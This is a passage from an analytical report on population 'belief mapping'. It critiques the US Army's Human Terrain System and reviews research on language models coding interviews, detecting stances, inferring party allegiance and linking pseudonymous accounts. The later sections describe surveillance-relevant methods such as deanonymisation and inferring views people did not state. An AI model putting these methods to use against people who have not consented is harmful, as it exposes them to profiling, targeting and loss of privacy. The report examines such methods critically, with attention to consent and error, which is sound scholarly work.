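Some Afghans did speak openly to armed men. Sims writes that Evans once crossed a wheat field in Helmand with a British patrol that was avoiding footpaths because of mines. A man shouted at them that the British had told farmers to grow wheat instead of poppies and were now walking all over it. But being willing to complain to soldiers does not imply consent to be recorded in a military file. Fear is a problem for accuracy as well as ethics, because someone too afraid to refuse an interview may also be too afraid to answer honestly.

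The board also thought anthropologists would not always be able to distinguish themselves from soldiers, which would make it hard to disclose who they were. It thought their duty to advise the unit that employed them would conflict with their duty to protect the people they interviewed.

The gravest of the board's objections was that the information teams gave field commanders could help to select "specific populations as targets of U.S. military operations". Using fieldwork this way would break the rule against harm, whatever the researcher had intended.

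Finally, the board feared that if foreigners came to associate anthropology with the American military, they might become hostile to anthropologists outside the programme and to the people who talked to them. The statement gives no example, but the fear is reasonable, given the wariness that sociologists met in Chile after Camelot.

In December 2009, after a longer inquiry, an association commission concluded that the programme's research could "no longer be considered a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology". It objected to a combination of conditions: military missions determined the research, no outside body reviewed it, and teams collected data for counterinsurgency, during a war, in a potentially coercive setting. The commission advised the association to tell job seekers that the programme was incompatible with the discipline's ethics. More than 1,000 anthropologists also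 signed a pledge to avoid counterinsurgency work.

### The replies

McFate and Fondacaro's main defence of the program was that ignorance of the local society gets people killed. Early in the Iraq war, many Marines saw black flags on houses as a sign of hostility, the opposite of a white flag, when Shia families were flying them for religious reasons. A special forces officer said American troops had mistaken celebratory gunfire at weddings for an attack. McFate and Fondacaro write that they believed, "perhaps naively", that understanding a society restrains violence. Adam Silverman, who served with a team in Iraq, described his job as telling the commander what the population wanted and always promoting options that did not involve killing.

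This is a strong argument for teaching soldiers about flags and weddings, but not necessarily for having researchers interview villagers under escort, since the Army could have learned both facts from a book or an Iraqi employee. Ben Connable, a Marine intelligence officer, argued in *All Our Eggs in a Broken Basket* (2009) that the programme was undermining the forces' own cultural competence. He thought the military should develop such knowledge itself, and that officers trained in social science could do the work.

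Fondacaro also thought the anthropologists had set an impossible test. He told Sims that they wanted proof that nobody could ever use the programme's work to target individuals, and that most major works of anthropology would fail that test too. He is right that any good ethnography could help an army, but an anthropologist who publishes a book does not hand it to an armed unit currently operating among the people it describes. His reply also addresses only the targeting of individuals, whereas the board had written about populations. A commander can do great harm to a village without knowing anyone's name, as the bombing of Vietnamese hamlets showed.

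*Anthro vs. the Army* (2007), a post by the Washington research centre CNAS, also defended the programme, attributing the board's statement to opposition to the Iraq war. The board did condemn the war in its conclusion, but its points about consent and harm would apply equally in a war it supported, so its motive doesn't refute them. Evans says the programme should never have called itself anthropology, since it employed few anthropologists and its staff had no time for proper ethnography. That might free the other staff from the association's code, but the concerns about the villager's consent and safety would remain.

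### The evidence on targeting

The programme's rules barred teams from choosing targets for attack, but the first team began work in its brigade's intelligence office. McFate and Fondacaro admit that this threatened to draw the team into such targeting, and Schweitzer called the placement "dead wrong". Yet years later, Evans's team in Helmand also worked inside the intelligence staff. Evans calls the Human Terrain System "absolutely an intelligence program" and thinks its leaders were foolish to deny it, but he insists that this did not involve teams in lethal targeting.

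Davies says that some commanders demanded help with targeting and that the teams refused. He adds that a tiny minority valued cultural knowledge only because they thought it would help them find insurgents. González cites a 2011 report in *Nature* that an employee had helped with interrogations in Afghanistan. Sims reports that in the summer of 2007 the first team's interviews with residents were valuable in planning Operation Maiwand, an offensive to drive the Taliban out of a district of Ghazni. He does not say whether the interviews helped the brigade find fighters, spare civilians, or both.

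None of these accounts describes a case in which a team named someone whom soldiers then killed or captured. This is only moderate evidence against the harshest version of the charge, because the Army classified so many of the reports. The milder version, that interviews could feed military operations, is true, and it happened with the first team. The main safeguard against interviews being turned into a list of names was individual team members' willingness to refuse a colonel, and they had no control over who read their reports afterwards.

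### Bad management or a bad idea

A better-run programme would have avoided many of the failures. It could have interviewed its recruits, taught them to shoot and told them where they were going. Green argues that the programme had largely made these changes by 2012 under Colonel Sharon Hamilton, who took over after McFate and Fondacaro left in 2010. If the programme had expanded more slowly, it might also have produced software that people wanted to use.

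Even fluent, experienced and honest teams would have arrived with soldiers and reported to a commander who could order an attack, so villagers would still have had good reason to be careful about what they said. Better staff can reduce these problems by asking less intrusive questions, leaving out names and refusing improper requests, but cannot eliminate them while working for one side in the fighting.

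Understanding the population could also achieve only so much. Evans says that supporters promoted the teams as what would make counterinsurgency work, which he calls unrealistic. The sociologist Paul Joseph thought the concept failed because it did not change the war's strategy. A team could tell a colonel that people resented the government he was defending, but neither the team nor the colonel could replace that government.

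González calls the programme "a bad idea that was badly mismanaged". That seems right about armed interviewing, but it is too harsh for the cases of the irrigation workers and the inflated prices, where somebody asked how a place worked and the Army stopped doing damage. Such work required curiosity and access to the commander, but not a record of who believed what.

### What came after

A small office at the same Army command, the Global Cultural Knowledge Network, outlasted the programme and kept its archive. It began with an officer, three social scientists, a mapping specialist and a knowledge manager, and an intelligence officer at the command called it a "nucleus" that could expand quickly. In 2016 *USA Today* reported that the Human Terrain System was still alive under a new name. Davies (2016), in *Institutional Failure*, dismissed this as sensationalism because operations had ceased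 in 2014. Davies's view is more convincing if the programme means teams in the field, since the office began with six people rather than 30 teams. Congress had also authorised a pilot in the Pacific, but Price says that nobody funded it.

The job title also remained in use after the programme ended. The bibliography of González's *Ethnographic Intelligence* (2017) includes 2015 advertisements from contractors seeking "human terrain" analysts. Price describes similar posts that required a top secret clearance but often only a bachelor's degree. These analysts would work on information that others had collected, so the new arrangement removed both the armed interview and the chance to ask follow-up questions.

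Military doctrine still addresses populations but no longer uses the term "human terrain". The Joint Staff's *Joint Concept for Human Aspects of Military Operations* (2016) is about influencing the will and decisions of "relevant actors" and shaping their behaviour. Others now prefer "human geography", the study of how people's lives relate to the places they live in. Judd Devermont, a former White House director for African affairs, recommends it as richer and more objective than human terrain, which he says treated populations as part of the battlefield. His *Human Geography Is Mission-Critical* (2024) describes how the data company Fraym combines surveys, satellite images and machine learning to map attitudes down to one square kilometre. Devermont sits on Fraym's board, and his employer has a financial interest in the company.

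Devermont's best example is civilian. Health officials in Migori County, Kenya, used Fraym's maps to find groups hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines and to learn which media they followed. The adult vaccination rate rose from 29.9% in March 2022 to 45% in February 2023, and the county did better than the national average. Officials also enlisted religious leaders and changed how they distributed the vaccine, so the maps can explain only part of the increase, and Devermont doesn't compare Migori with a county that took the same steps without the maps.

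Making such a map doesn't require sending soldiers to people's doors, which answers the objection about armed escorts but not the one about how the map is used. Devermont also wants American officials to consult these maps when they judge whether a population will fight, and to refine their "messaging, diplomacy, and operations" over Taiwan.

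## Extracting beliefs and values from interviews with language models

RAND needed a code system and a topic index before anyone could compare its thousands of pages of Vietnam interviews. A language model can apply such a code system directly to a transcript, and in tests from 2025 and 2026 the better models often did so about as well as trained people. The models did worse when speakers only hinted at what they meant. There is evidence, some of it old, that a model can make more mistakes with one group of speakers than with another. This is a serious fault in a belief map, which people mostly use to compare groups.

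### From transcript to table

Extraction starts with a codebook, a list of categories with a definition for each. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) uses one for interviews in which parents in Bangladesh talked about their eldest child's future. The codebook separates ambitions, such as wanting a son to become a doctor, from aspirations, such as hoping that he will live with dignity. Wanting a child to attend a religious school counts as a religious aspiration, but having a child who already attends one does not, because the category covers only hopes.

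Someone then transcribes the recordings, translates them if necessary and removes names. The model receives the codebook with either a whole transcript or one answer at a time, and returns the categories that apply, with the words that support each one. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026) describes a tool that stores every label beside its passage so that a researcher can check it. On 23 interviews about how researchers look after their data, the tool's labels matched the earlier human coding perfectly for three categories, such as whether the person had mentioned ethics review. Those categories are topics, which are easier to identify than beliefs. Even when the model quotes a speaker accurately, its label can be wrong, for example if it treats a joke as a belief.

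People should also code some transcripts themselves and compare their results with the model's before they trust the rest. *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) did this for two of its five focus groups, found that the results largely overlapped, and used the model for the other three. An analyst then only has to count the labels by village, age or any other grouping.

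Models code interviews much better with a codebook than without one. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer et al., 2026) cites a 2025 study of medical education by Jennings and colleagues. GPT-4o agreed with human coders on 96% of decisions when it applied their codebook. When GPT-4 had to devise its own categories, only 31% matched the human ones, and the researchers judged 42% unreasonable. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), a model read interviews with survivors of gun violence and generated about 3,000 categories on average, far too many to use. A second step cut them to fewer than 100, but the shorter list was more likely to include invented, distorted or stereotyped categories. An operator who doesn't yet know what a population cares about therefore still needs someone to read many of the interviews.

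### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement can be misleading when a belief is rare. Suppose a person and a model each read 1,000 answers and each find a certain belief in 100 of them, but only 50 of those answers are the same. They also agree that 850 answers do not contain the belief, so they agree on 900 answers, or 90%. Two coders who handed out labels at random at the same rates would agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa measures how far the pair got from chance towards perfect agreement:

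(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the medical education study, agreement was 96% and the average kappa was 0.71. Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement beyond chance, but it works for any number of coders and for ratings on a scale. Researchers conventionally want an alpha of at least 0.667 before they draw even tentative conclusions.

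Another common measure, F1, ignores the answers that both coders left blank. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that match the person's, with recall, the share of the person's labels that the model also applied. In the example both are 0.5, so F1 is 0.5.

All of these use the human coder as the standard, which may understate the model's accuracy. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) traced many apparent model errors to human coders not following their own definitions. In one dataset, these lapses accounted for 96% of the labels the model seemed to have added wrongly.

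### Values in twelve long interviews

Values are harder to code than topics because people rarely name them. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, March 2026) tested models on 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, anxieties and families. Two of the researchers work for an investment firm, and the paper presents such interviews as a way to anticipate what consumers will want. Translators put the interviews into English. Six experts, including anthropologists and economists, then chose each speaker's most prominent values from Schwartz's ten basic values, and a majority vote determined the top three for each interview.

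Four open-weight models did the same task with four styles of instruction, reading each interview either whole or in pieces. The table gives average scores out of 100. The ranking score gives extra weight to agreement on the top-ranked values. The experts' row shows how well each expert matched the combined judgement of the others.

| | Overlap of the top three (F1) | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
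| Qwen3 (30 billion parameters) | 56.6 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 52.1 | 34.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion) | 50.3 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (8 billion) | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| Experts | 58.2 | 52.0 |

An F1 of 56.6 means Qwen got about 1.7 of the three values right on average. Picking three of the ten at random would get 0.9 right on average and score 30, so the small DeepSeek model did worse than chance. Qwen came close to the experts at identifying which values mattered, but with 12 interviews, a gap of less than two points isn't good evidence that either was better. Qwen was clearly worse than the experts at putting the values in order.

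The experts were a weak benchmark. Their agreement with each other was low, with an alpha of 0.389, far below the usual minimum, and the study did not include a questionnaire in which the speakers rated their own values. Llama's answers varied less between sets of instructions than the experts' answers did between people, which Kostina and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. An operator who got the same answer from several runs might wrongly take the consistency as proof that the answer was right.

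The study also combined the models by letting three of them vote, which raised F1 by about 9.5 points over the average of the individual models. That average is only 46, because it includes the DeepSeek model, so a typical trio scored about 55. Qwen alone scored slightly higher. Voting is useful for someone who does not know which model is best, but these results do not show that it beats choosing a good one.

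All four models assigned the value of security much more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues suggest that the models may have detected something the experts overlooked, but a shared bias from training seems at least as likely, since all four differed from the experts in the same direction. Such a bias would matter in the hypothetical district from the first section, where the propagandist chose stories about bandits because hill villagers most often put security first. He relied on the ranking, which models get wrong most often, and on security, which they over-report.

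### Interviews with Rohingya refugees and their hosts

The 2023 study by Ashwin and colleagues used transcripts of 2,407 interviews with parents who were either Rohingya refugees in Cox's Bazar or their Bangladeshi neighbours. The language models it tested are long obsolete, but it is still an unusually careful test of whether errors depend on who is speaking. The interviews had about 13 questions each, and answers averaged 14 words. Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews by hand. The researchers then gave ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 detailed definitions and worked examples for 19 categories. For comparison, they trained small conventional classifiers on the sociologists' codes, and they held back 200 interviews for testing.

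ChatGPT agreed with the sociologists on 91% of labels, but high agreement is easier to reach when most categories are rare. Its average F1 was 0.41, compared with 0.54 for the small classifiers and under 0.3 for both versions of Llama. All three language models also applied most categories too often. The sociologists recorded secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while for ChatGPT the ratio was about three. ChatGPT's labels therefore made the parents' hopes look much less religious than the sociologists' labels did.

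The researchers then checked whether a speaker's refugee status, sex, education, income and other traits predicted the errors. These traits predicted errors in one of 19 categories for the small classifiers and in many for the language models. In the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children significantly more often than their hosts did. ChatGPT's labels did not show this difference. They instead suggested that parents whose eldest child was a boy had low ambitions more often, which the sociologists' codes did not support. An aid agency using ChatGPT's labels to plan its work with schools could have concentrated on the wrong families.

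Translation may explain part of this. Transcribers put Rohingya speech into Bengali, and software then translated the Bengali into English, so some refugees' words were translated one more time than their hosts' were. Using a better model in the last step can't recover meaning lost in an earlier one.

### Tests on newer models

Ashwin and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the journal version of the study, published in 2025. Newer models are clearly better on average. The nearest test to the Rohingya case is by Marston and colleagues, who compared 46 models with expert coders on 150 transcripts about unmet needs in a refugee camp. Several models were as reliable as experienced human coders. Models differed in how well they recognised fears for physical safety, accounts of discrimination, and needs that speakers expressed indirectly. A refugee may, for example, describe discrimination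 only by saying that a clinic kept turning her away.

These results call for some caution. The researchers' organisation, KoboToolbox, has built AI coding into its own software, although the experts who set the standard did not help write the models' instructions. To protect real refugees' privacy, the study used English transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Such text may be easier for a model to code than the speech of a frightened person talking through an interpreter. Because the refugees were invented, the study also cannot show whether errors vary with a real speaker's background.

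Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, got much worse results with 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. The best of seven models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an average F1 of only 0.41 on the main set of features. On a smaller set, two human coders missed about half of the features but wrongly added one only 4% of the time. The models tended to add features wrongly rather than miss them, as ChatGPT had with the Rohingya interviews. Most models also did worse on texts from Oceania and North America, so the culture a text describes evidently affected how well they could annotate it. The texts were anthropologists' accounts rather than interviews, and stronger models have appeared since.

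Current models may label clear English text as well as people do, even when their labels differ. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three people and five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, apply 72 categories to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI service. The people's labels overlapped much more with one another's than with the models' (0.52 against 0.30, where 1 means identical labels). Another expert then compared pairs of label sets without knowing who had produced them. When one set came from a person and the other from a model, the expert preferred the person's labels 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that chance could easily produce. This is one expert's opinion of labels for teachers' messages, and labels of similar overall quality could still have unevenly distributed errors.

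The evidence on unevenness is mixed. Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, had three small open-weight models summarise the life stories of 154 Black and white Americans. One man described growing up in Black communities with few good experiences of white people, and a summary said he had a "hatred for white people". Psychology researchers who checked the summaries of eight interviews found racial stereotypes only in those of Black speakers. When the instructions included the speaker's race and sex, all three models listed self-awareness or personal growth less often as a value of Black men. But most measured shifts were small, and privacy rules on the interviews kept the team from testing large commercial models.

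*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found no reliable difference in error between demographic groups in any of its 21 tests, although in one dataset a model disagreed with Black raters 38% of the time and with other groups 23% to 30% of the time. These groups were people judging a text, not people speaking in it, so the result only indirectly addresses the concern about the Rohingya.

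A model can make more errors about some groups than others without being prejudiced. If it misses indirect complaints from everyone, it will miss more in a group whose members have learned to complain indirectly. Similarly, a model that over-reports good news could make a map least accurate in the places with the most grievances. *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026) reports that a model used to code interviews from American health centres emphasised what was going well and under-reported problems.

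None of these newer studies repeats the Rohingya test with a leading model and real interviews from a similar population. The problem has probably shrunk as the overall error rate has fallen, but anyone making a new map still has to check for it.

### How uneven errors create false differences

Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups hold a belief. The model detects it in 90% of those who hold it in Group A but only 70% in Group B, perhaps because people in B speak a dialect. In both groups it wrongly assigns the belief to 5% of the others. The map then shows:

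Group A: 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.39

Group B: 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.31

The eight-point gap is not real. Interviewing more people would not remove it, only make it look more certain. A campaign might spend its money on Group A because of the gap, or take Group B's lower figure as a sign that an earlier campaign there had worked.

The formula from the first section, which corrects a total using the model's two error rates, can widen the false gap between the groups. An analyst who checks both groups together would find an average detection rate of 80% and adjust the shares to about 45% and 35%, a gap of nearly 11 points. With each group's own error rates, the same formula gives 40% for both.

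Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, offer a more general solution called design-based supervised learning. Experts hand-code a random sample of the texts, and the analyst uses the model's mistakes in the sample to estimate its mistakes everywhere else. Each text gets a corrected value:

corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ chance of selection

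The second term applies only to texts in the hand-coded sample. In the simplest version, the prediction is the language model's label, counted as 1 or 0.

Say each group has 5,000 interviews and experts code 200 of them, so every interview has a 4% chance of selection. Dividing by 0.04 counts each mistake 25 times, because each checked interview represents 25. In Group B's sample, about 80 people hold the belief. The model misses 24 of them and wrongly adds 6 others, so its count is 18 too low. Across the whole group that is 450 interviews, or 9%, and adding this to the model's estimate of 31% gives 40%. In Group A the model misses 8 and wrongly adds 6, so the correction is only 50 interviews, or 1%, and the corrected share is also 40%.

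A real sample would give less exact results. The margin of error would be about 4 points for Group A and 5 for Group B, compared with 7 if the analyst used only the 200 hand-coded interviews. The model's labels therefore still help, and they help more for Group A, where the model makes fewer mistakes.

In the full method, a small statistical model first learns from the hand-coded texts to predict a human label from the language model's label and other information. It predicts each text's label using only what it learned from other texts, so that it can't memorise the answers. The correction works even if the language model's labels are badly biased, provided that the researcher knows each text's chance of being selected for hand-coding and that every text had some chance.

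Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In one, a model was 78% accurate at detecting misinformation in 500 texts, and its estimate of the share containing misinformation was off by 9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true figure in about 95% of trials. Intervals based on the model's labels alone contained it in fewer than 1%, while intervals corrected using 100 hand-coded texts contained it in 96%.

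Researchers can use hand-coded transcripts to correct a language model's totals, which weakens one of the Rohingya study's arguments for training a small classifier instead. Ashwin and colleagues reasoned that researchers need these transcripts anyway to check for bias, so they may as well train a classifier on them. After correction, labelling errors mainly widen the margin of error, so researchers can use whichever program leaves the smaller margin.

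A random sample coded by experts also protects against wishful analysis. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) warns that rewording the instructions can change a study's conclusions, by accident or on purpose. An official who wants to hear that a district is becoming friendlier could have staff try different instructions until the map shows this. If experts have already coded a random sample, the corrected totals should stay about the same whichever instructions staff use.

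The method corrects totals and comparisons, but not the entry for any one person. The whole collection has to be available when experts draw the sample, so last year's corrections may not suit this year's interviews. The method also assumes that the experts are right, which is doubtful for judgements on which they often disagreed, such as the values in the Chinese interviews. It cannot correct for people nobody interviewed, such as the committed fighters missing from RAND's interviews in Vietnam.

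### Interviews conducted by a model

A model can also ask the questions, which could remove the shortage of interviewers that kept earlier maps small. In *Can AI interview?* (October 2026), Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues published what they describe as the first direct comparison of data from AI-led and human-led interviews. They randomly assigned university students to a text chat with either a trained but inexpert human interviewer or a small open-weight model. The students knew which they had. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide about times when a student had needed help, and could ask follow-up questions. The analysis covers 41 interviews.

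| | Model | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of interview | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Average time to write a question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| How specific the answers were (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The model collected 65% more text in about the same time, mostly because it wrote questions faster. A human interviewer talking to someone face to face would not need 39 seconds to ask the next question. People gave human interviewers longer and slightly more detailed answers, but both differences could be due to chance in a sample this small. The study cannot rule out a human advantage in detail of up to about 0.7 points, which would mean that the model's interviews had lost real depth.

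Candour is harder to judge, because the researchers had no way to check whether what the students wrote was true. Five of the 20 students who talked to the model skipped a total of 22 questions, while none of the 21 who talked to a person skipped any. Students may find it easier to refuse a machine, or they may have tired of the model's constant follow-ups. If refusing is easier, people may give fewer dishonest answers out of politeness, but the interviewer also learns less.

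They also report no cost per interview. A program could save interviewers' time, since a thousand half-hour interviews would take a person 500 hours and a program can hold many at once. Somebody must still recruit participants, which these researchers did with posters and free lunches. They also had to supervise the software. On the first day it repeated questions and in one interview produced long irrelevant passages, so they discarded all four of that day's AI interviews and revised the software.

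Voice interviews let participants speak instead of typing. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) describes interviews that participants could start from a link, without an appointment, but does not test whether the transcripts were accurate or whether the answers were as rich as those a human interviewer would have obtained. The section on the dual-use debate covers much larger public interview projects.

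The model in the Danish experiment ran on the researchers' own computer, so no AI company received the students' answers. This setup helps keep answers confidential, but it would also let an intelligence service interview people without any AI company noticing.

### Speaking to a state

The students risked nothing by being honest, but people under occupation, or talking to a state that can arrest them, have good reason to give a safe answer. Neither a better model nor the correction can detect this. Suppose 40% of residents in each of two villages distrust the police. In one village they all say so, but in the other, which is beside the police station, half of those who distrust the police claim to trust them. The transcripts will show 40% distrust in the first village and 20% in the second. Experts who hand-code the transcripts will read the same false answers as the model and agree with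 its labels, so kappa will be high and the correction will be zero.

Fear can also make people exaggerate. A prisoner may tell his captors that his comrades are demoralized because he thinks they want to hear it, and a refugee who depends on aid may describe whichever needs seem most likely to bring more. Such answers can make the map of a population's beliefs inaccurate even if everything else these people say is true.

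An AI interviewer might help people answer candidly if they fear the opinion of the person in front of them, such as a neighbour working as an interpreter. It is unlikely to help if they fear whoever will read the file, because an army's chatbot keeps a record of exactly what they type, and an officer could also look for the questions they skipped.

Survey researchers sometimes avoid this with a list experiment. They show half the people three harmless statements, and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the armed group". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.5 and 1.8, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has had to admit it. The method needs many respondents and tests one prepared statement at a time, so it cannot reveal a belief the researchers had not thought of. But it usually hides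 each person's answer even from the people running the survey, whereas an interview transcript records what one person said and can identify that person even without a name.

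## Inferring beliefs from social media posts and predicting unstated ones

An analyst reading social media posts usually can't ask the writer what they meant. Suppose a man posts that the police took his brother's motorbike and should be ashamed. Labelling his attitude to the police is called stance detection. An analyst might also use his posts about football and music to guess which party he supports, which is called attribute inference, or try to predict his opinion of a vaccine he has never mentioned. Language models are fairly good at labelling plainly stated stances and clearly better than chance at guessing party allegiance from ordinary talk. Their predictions about subjects a person has never mentioned are often close to chance.

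### Labelling a stated stance

Oded (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, sorted Reddit comments on the Israel-Gaza war into pro-Israel, pro-Palestinian and undefined. A trained annotator first labelled 1,057 comments by hand, and GPT-4o mini's labels matched 87% of these. Because running a large model on all 2.7 million comments would have been expensive, Oded had GPT-4o mini label about 38,000 more and used those to train a small conventional classifier to label the rest. The small classifier's F1 score was 79 out of 100, compared with 88 for GPT-4o mini.

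The small classifier labelled 13% of the pro-Israel comments as pro-Palestinian, but only 6.5% of the pro-Palestinian ones as pro-Israel. Such errors make the two groups look more alike than they are, so Oded used the error rates to correct comparisons between them. On average, pro-Israel comments received 5.3 more net votes than pro-Palestinian ones before the correction and 6.8 more after it. Oded treats these figures as lower and upper limits, because the correction assumes that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to how people voted.

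The 87% measures agreement with one annotator, and people often disagree about stance. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting, and all four agreed on only 37.5% of them. In 94% of comparisons, the model matched the consensus of three students at least as closely as the fourth student did. It did less well on news about the war in Ukraine. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.77 between two people who labelled 150 sentences, but only 0.62 and 0.58 between the model and each person.

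Most of this evidence is in English. Barbu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *AI in Support of StratCom*, tested five models in both English and Latvian for NATO's strategic communications research centre in Riga. They used 19 English and four Latvian news articles, mainly about damage to a Baltic gas pipeline. The models had to pick out people, places and events, identify what the article implied about each, and decide whether that was positive, negative or neutral. Reviewers marked an answer correct only if every part of it made sense. Adding up the results for people, places and events gives these totals:

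| Model | Correct in English | Correct in Latvian |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 117 of 123 (95%) | 223 of 314 (71%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 72 of 81 (89%) | 109 of 131 (83%) |
| GPT-4 | 36 of 42 (86%) | 80 of 85 (94%) |
| Mistral Nemo | 66 of 89 (74%) | 109 of 127 (86%) |
| Gemini Pro | 71 of 99 (72%) | 197 of 224 (88%) |

Three of the five models scored higher in Latvian, which is surprising because the language has so little training data. The reviewers marked only the answers a model gave, so omissions did not lower its score. GPT-4 gave few answers and got most of them right, while Mistral Large made 196 judgements about events in four Latvian articles, 73 of them wrong. A single reviewer marked all the Latvian answers. Barbu and colleagues conclude that Latvian output needs closer human checking, but their other tasks support this better than the sentiment scores do. Journalists also tend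 to name their subjects and write full sentences, so the test may not show how well models handle social media posts.

### Sarcasm and indirect criticism

Models have much more trouble identifying a view when the writer only hints at it. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, scored texts for difficulty on seven features, including whether the text names its target, whether it is sarcastic, and whether the reader needs to see an earlier comment. Among 1,960 texts whose authors took a side, accuracy was 75.5% for the easiest group, 60.5% for the middle group and 32.3% for the hardest.

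On easier texts, the models too often labelled writers as opposed to something, but on the hardest texts they usually labelled them as having no stance. In one collection of tweets, they gave that label to 68 of the 87 hostile tweets in the hardest group. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026) gives an example from another model, which classified a critical post about "women wearing black robes" as neutral.

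GPT-4o, released in 2024, was the strongest model in Niu and Zhang's test. It did far better than GPT-4o mini on moderately difficult tweets, but answered "no stance" even more often on some of the hardest ones. On those, plain instructions worked as well as any other method tested, including looking up encyclopaedia articles and having several copies of the model debate. Newer models probably recognise more irony. But if a post is a reply and the analyst has not collected the original post, the information needed to infer a stance may be missing.

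As with interviews, these mistakes matter most where people have learned to complain indirectly. A district whose residents are frightened could be recorded as contented. Telling the model to look for implied views is risky, because Niu and Zhang found that such instructions could reduce the number of missed stances but also led the model to attribute views to people who had not expressed them.

### Guessing allegiance from ordinary talk

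Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked GPT-4o and a small Llama model to classify Americans as Republicans or Democrats from their online discussions. They used 3,511 Debate.org members who had stated their party, and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were well received in one of two partisan forums. The researchers excluded comments made in those two forums and separated political discussions from other discussions. They scored the models by macro F1, the average of the two parties' F1 scores, on which guessing gets about 50 out of 100.

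GPT-4o scored 61 when given a single batch of non-political text from Reddit. Combining a user's texts raised the score to 80. The best way to combine them was to keep only the texts on which the model reported the most confidence and take a majority vote. The same method scored 69 on Debate.org. GPT-4o did about as well as random guessing on texts where it reported the lowest confidence and scored above 80 where it reported the highest, so an operator who has checked the confidence ratings can discard weak guesses and keep the rest.

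Posts about religion, economics and health revealed more about party preference than posts about sport or fashion. Some of the words that indicated a preference, such as "abortion" and "tax", were openly political, while others, such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift", had become associated with politics. A person who avoids political argument online may therefore still reveal which party they prefer.

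The test was easier than the real task, because everyone in it was a known partisan and the two parties were about equally represented. The models could choose only between the two parties, so they would have assigned one even to someone who dislikes both. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their users were more willing than average to reveal their politics. Their study doesn't measure how well a model would detect the allegiance of someone trying to hide it.

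Personality is harder to infer. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), models that read a person's writing and answered a personality questionnaire on that person's behalf mostly gave answers close to the population average. These answers can have a low average error because most people are near the average, but they reveal little about the individual. GPT-4 did better on some traits.

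A model may be able to identify a writer who posts under a pseudonym. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes agents that collect a pseudonymous user's posts and build a profile from them without supervision. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested whether a model could tell that two accounts belonged to one person. The model extracted identifying details from the text, searched for similar accounts and compared the best candidates. At best, it found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none. Replacing names with usernames therefore protects the people in a belief map much less than it once did.

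### Predicting an opinion from other opinions

To predict a view that someone has never expressed, an analyst can use the person's demographics or their other beliefs. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, compared the two using 5,775 Debate.org users who had voted on propositions such as "Euthanasia should be legal". Nine small open-weight models predicted the most recent 20% of each user's votes. The models received no information about the user, a demographic description, the user's earlier votes, or both the description and the votes. The researchers removed earlier votes on nearly identical propositions so that the models could not copy the answer.

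These are the average macro F1 scores, on which guessing again gets about 50:

| Subject | No information | Demographics | Earlier votes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Health | 49.0 | 54.9 | 54.2 | 55.9 |
| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| **All subjects** | **50.5** | **56.0** | **56.5** | **57.8** |

Demographics and earlier votes were about equally useful overall, and having both added little. However, the demographic description could include the user's political and religious ideology. Predicting from a user's agnosticism that he rejects a proposition about God is very different from inferring that belief from his age or income. The study therefore overstates how useful ordinary demographics such as age and income are on the subjects where demographics seem to do best.

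The best model scored 63.5 with both kinds of information, and larger models might do better. Malone and colleagues did not test any leading commercial model or check how well people could make the same predictions. Scores mostly fell once a user's record contained over 50 earlier votes, perhaps because small models handle long inputs poorly.

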